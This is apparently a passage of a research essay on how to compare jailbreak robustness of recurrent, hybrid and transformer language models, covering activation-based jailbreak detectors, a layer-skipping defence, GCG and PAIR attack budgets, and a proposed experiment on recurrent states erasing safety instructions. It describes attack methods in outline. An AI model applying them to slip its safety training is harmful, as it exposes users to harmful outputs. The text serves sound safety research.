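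Kadali and Papalexakis label the scores as F1, but almost all of them are whole multiples of 1/240 for GPT-J and of 1/400 for Mamba, as accuracy (the share of prompts classified correctly) would be. On GPT-J's attention outputs, 13 of the 18 results from three of the classifiers are exactly 77.1%, or 185 prompts out of 240, regardless of layer. These classifiers may all rely on the same crude cue, plausibly prompt length, since role-play jailbreaks are often long. The paper has no baseline that uses only length or vocabulary.

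It is also unclear which model the paper tested. It describes Mamba-2 and cites the work that introduced it, but the only Mamba weights in its references are Mamba-2.8b, an original Mamba model whose name is easy to misread as Mamba-2. The layer count doesn't distinguish them, because both designs have 64 layers at about this size.

### A larger study with the same method

A follow-up, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), extended the method to every layer of eight models. Seven were transformers from the GPT-J, Llama and Mistral families, and the eighth was Mamba-2.8b. The abstract again calls this last model "Mamba2", which makes it more likely that both studies used the same model.

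They could separate jailbreaks from benign prompts in all eight. They say Mamba's separability appears early and increases with depth, which doesn't quite match the earlier study, where the mixer's scores fell in the final layers. The difference could come from the choice of prompts or from the number of terms in the decomposition, which they fixed at 20 in the second study.

The transformers included base models, instruction-tuned models and an "abliterated" version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from which a developer had removed the tendency to refuse. The classifiers worked well on all of them. If the layer activity they used reflected a conflict between the jailbreak and the model's safety training, that signal should have been weak or absent in models that don't refuse. The classifiers seem to detect what kind of text the prompt is, which any good language model needs to represent to predict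 the next word.

For the same reason, the results on Mamba don't show that it recognises a request as forbidden. A classifier could probably separate recipes from poems using the same activations, but that wouldn't show that Mamba had a rule against either. Kadali and Papalexakis themselves warn that high separability in a layer doesn't mean that the layer causes the jailbreak.

Testing the classifier on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks would help to identify what it detects. If it flags a request for a pancake recipe written as a role-play jailbreak, it is responding to the style, but if it flags only harmful requests, with or without the role play, it is responding to the subject. Detecting successful jailbreaks is harder, because the classifier would have to separate the attacks that work from those that fail. That distinction doesn't exist for a base model, because it has no refusals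 to bypass.

Even on models that refuse, an internal harmfulness score may be a bad guide to which attacks succeed. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that such scores "anti-rank" successful jailbreaks, meaning they tend to put them in the wrong order. This is plausible because a good jailbreak disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, which could also lower the internal score. Success rates also depend on the choice of requests. In the same study, 11% of the requests used for one method got a harmful answer without any attack, compared with 5% of those used for another.

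### Skipping layers to block a jailbreak

Kadali and Papalexakis also used their classifiers as a defence. While the model reads a prompt, each layer's classifier estimates the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak, and the model skips any layer whose estimate is above 0.7. On the abliterated Llama model, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. Skipping only the attention parts of those layers stopped 61 jailbreaks and left 92 benign answers intact.

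This experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect than the classifiers do, because it changes the model's computation and observes the result. But Kadali and Papalexakis counted garbled, repetitive or cut-off answers to a jailbreak as successes for the defence, so it may work partly by damaging the model whenever the classifiers detect a suspicious prompt. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same collection, and neither set included optimised attacks. The 22 jailbreaks that got through were mostly role-play prompts that repeat their instructions many times.

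The paper did not test its layer-skipping defence on Mamba. It excluded base models because judging the safety of their output means little when they have no safety training. An instruction-tuned recurrent model would be a suitable subject, and skipping a layer could have an additional effect in such a model. If the model skips a recurrent layer while reading a jailbreak, the prompt never enters that layer's hidden state and can't influence later tokens through it.

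Neither study examined the hidden state. Kadali and Papalexakis recorded the output of Mamba's layers at each token, not what the layers stored for later tokens. This stored information matters for jailbreaks that build up over a conversation, where an attacker spends several turns establishing a role or a false premise before making the harmful request. In a recurrent model, the early turns might fade before the request arrives, which would weaken the attack, or they might displace the developer's safety instructions from the state, which would strengthen it. A researcher could test this by varying the amount of harmless conversation between the setup and the harmful request, and recording how often an instruction-tuned recurrent model complies.

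## What a controlled comparison must hold fixed

The controls needed to compare the robustness of a hybrid and a transformer depend on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher may want to know how architecture affects robustness when training is equal. A company choosing between two equally capable models may want to know which is harder to attack. A customer may only want to know how safe two products are as released.

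| Question | What to hold fixed | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| What does the architecture do? | Pretraining data, tokenizer, size, training compute, context length, post-training, chat template, system prompt, decoding, judge, attacker's budget | The layers under study, and any ability that results from them |
| Which of two equally capable models is more robust? | Scores on the abilities that the job and the attack require, test settings, judge, attacker's budget | Architecture and training |
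| How safe are two products? | Harmful requests, judge, attacker's budget | Everything the developers chose, including default system prompts |

Two models sometimes cannot be matched on both training and ability. For example, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) built the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid by taking the design of its transformer Olmo 3 and replacing three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that combines input-dependent decay with a delta rule like RWKV-7's. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hybrid reached Olmo 3's score on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer training tokens. A tester can therefore compare the two models after training on the same amount of text, when the hybrid scores higher, or match their scores by using an earlier version of the hybrid, which has been trained on only about half as much text.

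### Pretraining, size and context length

Pretraining data can influence a model's refusals before safety training begins. Recent web text contains chatbot conversations, including refusals and jailbreaks, whereas older collections such as the Pile contain almost none. If only the recurrent model was trained on the newer text, an effect of the data could be mistaken for an effect of the architecture.

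The models should also share a tokenizer, because attackers' budgets are often counted in tokens. Vocabularies range from about 30,000 to 150,000 tokens, according to *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how much computation jailbreaks need. A 20-token suffix from the larger vocabulary can hold more text and offers far more combinations to search.

Researchers can rarely match models on every aspect of size at once. When Ai2 gave Olmo Hybrid the same width and number of heads as Olmo 3, the hybrid had 7.7 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion. Removing two heads and narrowing the model reduced it to 7.0 billion and made its training speed similar to Olmo 3's. Models with similar parameter counts can also differ greatly in computation. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) gives the example of two vision transformers with about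 305 million parameters each, one of which needs four times as much computation per image because it cuts the image into smaller patches.

Context length matters because an attack fails if the model can't use the text that contains it. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, Merrill and colleagues found that the purely recurrent Falcon-Mamba scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens and zero at 64,000. Olmo Hybrid scored 92.7 and 85.0 at the same lengths. A jailbreak that spreads its set-up over 64,000 tokens would probably fail on Falcon-Mamba, and a tester could mistake this for robustness.

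The method used to extend the context can also confound a comparison. Ai2 used YaRN for Olmo 3 and DroPE for the released hybrid. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid beat Olmo 3 by 14.1 points with DroPE, but by only 6.0 when both models used YaRN.

Transformers also differ from one another. Ai2 trained the 26 OlmPool models, each with 7 billion parameters, on the same data and varied only the architecture. Combining three or more design choices found in the Olmo, Llama or Qwen families lowered long-context scores by up to 47%. A recurrent model may therefore beat one transformer and lose to another, so a study should use several transformer baselines or keep everything outside the recurrent layers the same.

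### Post-training and test settings

Extra safety training reduced Jamba 1.5 Mini's harmful answers, but more post-training doesn't always help. *Risk Under Pressure* tested Tulu 3 models that share one pretrained transformer but have been through different numbers of post-training stages. With ten attempts per request, an attack using fixed jailbreak templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after DPO, and 90% after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

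A matched pair therefore needs the same post-training data, stages and amount of training. Both models should also learn the same chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, because a model may refuse less reliably in an unfamiliar format. The tester should run both models first without a system prompt and then with an identical one, because a safety instruction could help one architecture more than the other.

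The decoding settings to hold fixed include inference software options and numerical precision as well as sampling temperature. Merrill and colleagues found that the post-trained Olmo Hybrid scored far worse unless they switched off two optimisations in vLLM, a common program for running language models. They suspect that one of these, compilation, introduces small numerical differences that build up over repeated updates of the hidden state. Leaving compilation on but storing the state in 32-bit precision gave similar scores to switching compilation off.

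A tester who uses the default settings could therefore attack a hybrid that is already malfunctioning. The malfunction could make the model look safe by garbling its answers, or vulnerable by weakening its refusals. Before any attack, the tester should check that both models reproduce their published scores.

The judge's errors can bias the comparison if the models write differently. Suppose both models give harmful answers to 20% of requests, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers. If it detects 90% of the transformer's harmful answers, the measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%. If it detects only 70% of the hybrid's, perhaps because they are shorter or more disorganised, the measured rate is 18%. The hybrid then appears four percentage points safer, although both models are equally harmful. Human reviewers should check a sample of answers from each model without knowing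 which model wrote them.

A comparison must also account for capability, since a model that can't write working malware will never give a harmful answer to a request for it. The tester can pair each harmful request with a harmless one that requires the same skill, such as an ordinary program of similar difficulty. If a model also fails the harmless task, its failure to complete the harmful one is weak evidence about its safety training.

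### What happened when vision researchers matched training

Vision researchers had a similar dispute over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out that studies favouring transformers had compared models that differed in size and training. They instead compared DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million. They trained each for 100 epochs, and both classified about 77% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly.

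After adversarial training, DeiT-S had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 had 26.4%. Bai and colleagues then replaced ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother function that DeiT-S uses. ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 35.5%, the same as DeiT-S's.

The gap was even larger under adversarial patches, where DeiT-S reached 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 19.7%. Neither model had adversarial training in this test, but DeiT-S had trained with strong data augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding a second augmentation raised it to 52.4%.

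Even with matched training, DeiT still did better on corrupted and unusual photographs, an advantage that Bai and colleagues attributed mainly to its attention-based design. But *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reported that redesigned convolutional networks did better than transformers on such images. Pinto and colleagues compared newer models of both types and found that neither type was clearly better on changed images, although they didn't test adversarial attacks.

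To find out what recurrence does, a researcher should replace only the layers that pass information between tokens. A network's architecture also includes parts that have nothing to do with attention, such as the GELU activation function. A released Mamba model differs from a transformer in its gates, short convolutions and feed-forward layers as well as its recurrence, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of recurrence.

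Merrill and colleagues used identical training data and optimiser settings for transformers, recurrent models and hybrids with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They also added feed-forward layers to Mamba-2, which normally has none, to make the rest of the network the same. Their Mamba-2 models did worse without these layers, so adding them didn't put Mamba-2 at a disadvantage.

### One shared recipe or a tuned recipe for each

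A shared training recipe can be unfair because it may suit one architecture better. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S with ResNet's recipe, it lost 6.6 points of accuracy on clean images and 8.4 under attack. When they trained ResNet with AdamW, the optimiser that DeiT uses, training collapsed. Even with its own recipe, DeiT reached only about 4% accuracy under attack until they introduced data augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, which raised it to about 44%.

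Pinto and colleagues object to forcing training recipes to be similar. They note that Bai and colleagues cut DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and dropped some of its usual techniques, which lowered its performance. Their own comparison uses each family's standard recipe. This is a good way to choose a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because a standard recipe also reflects how much work people have put into it. Language-model developers have spent far longer tuning transformers than recurrent models.

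Olmo Hybrid shows the same problem in post-training. Ai2 used much the same recipe for the hybrid as for Olmo 3. After DPO, the hybrid scored 4.5 points higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU but 13.4 points lower on the 2024 AIME math competition. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, who led the post-training, guesses that the hybrid is a different enough "student" to need training data from different teacher models. Refusal training could transfer just as unevenly to a new architecture.

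The best solution is to run the comparison twice, once with the same settings for both architectures and once with settings tuned separately for each. For the tuned version, researchers should give each architecture the same number of tuning trials and choose settings by performance on ordinary tasks and plain harmful requests. Using the test attacks to choose settings would tune the models to the test. A difference that appears in both versions is much more likely to come from the architecture.

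### Giving the attacker a fair chance

Most jailbreak methods come from research on transformers and use the wording, suffix lengths and placements that worked there, so they may be poorly suited to a recurrent model. For instance, they don't try to erase the hidden state. The opposite bias is also possible, because someone designing a hidden state poisoning attack has little reason to look for weaknesses in a transformer.

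Attacks can transfer poorly even between transformers. *Risk Under Pressure* optimised suffixes on a small Qwen model and used them on the larger Qwen3-8B, where the success rate levelled off at 15%. (Its methods section names a different source model, also a transformer.) A low success rate for transferred attacks on a hybrid would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of recurrence, so the tester should optimise the attack directly on each model.

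The method used there was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a suffix to a harmful request and changes it token by token to make an answer such as "Sure, here is" more likely. In each step, GCG uses gradients to find the 256 most promising substitutes at each position, tries 128 of the resulting suffixes, and keeps the best. If a recurrent model's gradients are uninformative, GCG becomes little more than a random search.

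A tester can check for gradient masking by replacing the token substitutes chosen using the gradient with random ones. If the gradient-based substitutes work better than random ones on the transformer but not on the recurrent model, the recurrent model's low attack success rate may come from gradient masking. Other warning signs are a gradient-free search that succeeds more often than GCG with the same budget, and a success rate that falls when the attacker gets a larger budget.

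The tester should also try blocking the gradient through the step size Δ, which strengthened the attack on the small and base VMamba image classifiers. An equivalent adaptation for a transformer might block or rescale the gradient through its attention weights. The tester should put the same amount of work into attacking each architecture, including the computation used to develop the attacks.

Counting only queries makes very different attacks look equally cheap. *Risk Under Pressure* estimates that reading or writing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes 2NL operations, and it counts a gradient calculation as three such passes. The search in one GCG step then costs

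(128 + 3) × 2NL.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and a sequence of 100 tokens, one GCG step takes about 180 trillion operations. Generating a 250-token answer to a jailbreak template takes 3.5 trillion, yet each counts as one step towards the same ten-step limit. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate, and the template attack needed 23 trillion.

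The formula leaves out the computation needed to attend to earlier tokens, which grows with prompt length and is lower in a hybrid. For long prompts, the tester should therefore count the actual operations. At those lengths, an attacker with a fixed amount of computation could make more attempts against the hybrid, which is a real disadvantage of an efficient model.

Measuring time on a graphics processor (GPU) instead could have the opposite effect. With the settings it needed for reliable answers, Olmo Hybrid initially generated text at 0.5 to 0.9 times Olmo 3's speed, although later software recovered much of the difference. A time limit would have protected the hybrid only because its software was immature. Query counts are still worth reporting, because a provider can detect or limit repeated queries.

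A comparison should use more than one attack, because the choice of attack can reverse a ranking. *Risk Under Pressure* compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The extra training raised the success rate of GCG, which optimises a string, from 36% to 67%, but lowered that of PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, from 98% to 75%. The safety training had used ordinary language, which may explain why it helped against PAIR and not against GCG. The ranking of two architectures could likewise depend on the attack.

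### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose an attack succeeds on one model 20% of the time and on another 25%. If a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent prompts needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection (the power). *Risk Under Pressure* used a version of HarmBench with only 200 harmful requests. By the same formula, that is enough to detect a difference of about 12 points, such as 20% against 32%.

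Running the same prompts on both models can reduce the number of prompts needed, because some requests are difficult for any attacker. If the attack succeeds on only the first model for 5% of requests and on only the second for 10%, about 460 shared prompts are enough. Near-duplicate prompts increase the number needed. If the 1,090 prompts come in groups of four rewordings, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs about 2,700 prompts.

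Testing on more prompts can't show whether a result would hold if the models were trained again. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the research organisation FAR.AI fine-tuned Pythia models of various sizes as text classifiers and attacked them with ten-token suffixes. Random differences between training runs and between nearby checkpoints sometimes affected robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and occasionally more than a tenfold increase did. Each size of Pythia had only one pretraining run, so FAR.AI used checkpoints from the last 3% of pretraining as a substitute for separate runs.

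The noise was worst in models without adversarial training, so refusal-trained models may vary less. But nobody seems to have measured this for recurrent models. The ten random seeds in *Risk Under Pressure* repeat the attack on the same weights, so they don't measure this variation either.

Suppose that retraining a model changes its attack success rate with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run of each architecture, the standard deviation of the difference is 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap in the example. With ten runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is 1.8 points, just small enough to detect that gap with 80% power. A researcher who has the compute to train only one large pair should present the result as a comparison of two models, not two architectures.

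### Pairs of models that already exist

No available pair meets all of these conditions, but several sets of models are useful for particular tests. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) trains 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2, hybrid and transformer models on the same data. The smaller models in the table, trained on the Pile, come from Mamba's developers, and Llewellyn and colleagues used them in their prompt-injection tests.

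| Models | What matches | What differs or is missing | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b, Mamba-2-2.7b, Mamba2attn-2.7b and Transformer++ 2.7b | Developer, tokenizer, 300 billion tokens of the Pile | Number and type of layers; no refusal training | Hidden-state poisoning, or new refusal training |
| 8B models of Waleffe and colleagues | Developer, size, training data | No refusal training | The same tests on larger models |
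| Granite-4.0-Micro and H-Micro | Developer, about 3 billion parameters, instruction tuning | Width, position encoding and possibly training | Jailbreak tests now |
| Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B | Developer, approximate size, most of the training recipe | Data mix, schedule and context method | Jailbreak tests on the DPO versions |

Ai2 calls Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 a "controlled comparison", and the documentation mostly supports this, but the exceptions could still matter. The hybrid used an improved data mix from a larger Olmo 3 model and a different schedule for lowering the learning rate. In mid-training, a later stage on selected data, Ai2 doubled the batch size and merged the results of two runs. Early trials with Olmo 3 7B's original data mix showed similar trends, so the data mix probably doesn't explain the hybrid's faster learning. Those trials didn't measure robustness, however.

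Olmo Hybrid has recurrent layers where Olmo 3 has sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend to only the latest 4,096 tokens. Both models keep full attention in the remaining quarter of their layers. Comparing them therefore tests the effect of replacing a short, exact memory with a recurrent state. In prompts shorter than the window, every attention layer in Olmo 3 can attend to the system prompt.

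The DPO versions of the hybrid and Olmo 3 are the best match for jailbreak tests. They share the same instruction-tuning and DPO data, although the hybrid was trained on extra tool-use examples in an earlier stage. Comparing the hybrid's DPO version with an Olmo 3 model that has also had reinforcement learning would mix the effects of architecture and reinforcement learning, which raised the success rate of template attacks on Tulu 3 from 67% to 90%. Merrill and colleagues say they haven't examined how the hybrid architecture affects safety.

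Researchers who train their own models can adapt existing training set-ups. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses the same recipe for recurrent and hybrid models, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The attention layers in its hybrids attend only to the latest 2,000 tokens, so those hybrids would be a poor test of whether full attention protects an early instruction.

### An experiment on refusal and recurrence

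One experiment could test whether recurrence erases a model's safety instructions and so makes it easier to jailbreak. It would compare three models with 1 billion parameters each: a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model, and a hybrid with three Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer.

1. Pretrain each architecture ten times on 160 billion tokens, using the same data and a new random seed each time. All other layers, the tokenizer and the context length stay the same.
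2. Train every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, once with shared settings and once with settings tuned separately for each architecture. Include harmless requests, so that a model can't succeed by refusing everything.
3. Write 1,100 distinct harmful requests, each with a harmless partner that needs the same skill. Keep all of them out of training.
4. Begin each prompt with a safety instruction and end it with the request. Between them, insert either a trigger or neutral text of the same length and format.
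5. Attack every model with plain requests, templates, PAIR and GCG. Add a version of GCG that also tries to lower Mamba-2's decay factors, and one that tries to draw the transformer's attention away from the safety instruction. Use both on the hybrid.

The OlmPool models took about 160,000 GPU hours to train, or roughly 6,200 each. By operation count, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens needs about a sixth as much computation as one OlmPool model. Thirty such pretraining runs would take around 30,000 GPU hours, with post-training and attacks adding to that. The pretraining alone would be expensive for a university group, but it would take less than a fifth of the GPU hours Ai2 used for OlmPool.

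Small models are easy to jailbreak, which could hide any difference between architectures. In *Risk Under Pressure*, all three attacks succeeded on 99% of requests to the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 within ten steps. Researchers comparing architectures should therefore use a separate set of requests to find a compute budget at which attacks on the transformer succeed about 20% of the time. They should fix that budget before the main test and publish the full curve of attack success against compute. They should also compare the averages of the ten training runs instead of treating all 11,000 answers per architecture as independent.

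If erasure is the cause, replacing neutral text with the trigger should raise attack success more in pure Mamba-2 than in the transformer. The increase should also be larger in models whose decay factors fall further while they process the trigger. If attention layers protect the safety instruction, the hybrid should resist the attack better than pure Mamba-2. If the gap between Mamba-2 and the transformer is just as large with neutral text, that would suggest that Mamba-2 learned to refuse less reliably or lost the instruction through ordinary forgetting. If the gap appears only with the shared settings, that would suggest that the recipe is the cause.

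Pure Mamba-2 may also be the weaker language model, as it was at this size in Merrill and colleagues' experiments. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with earlier transformer checkpoints that match Mamba-2 on the harmless partner requests. Finally, they should run the same attacks on the DPO versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, with the decay attack adapted to Gated DeltaNet. This comparison couldn't confirm the result by itself, because it has only one pretraining run per architecture and Olmo Hybrid uses a different recurrent layer from Mamba-2. But if the gap were reversed, researchers shouldn't extend the small models' result to larger hybrids without further tests.
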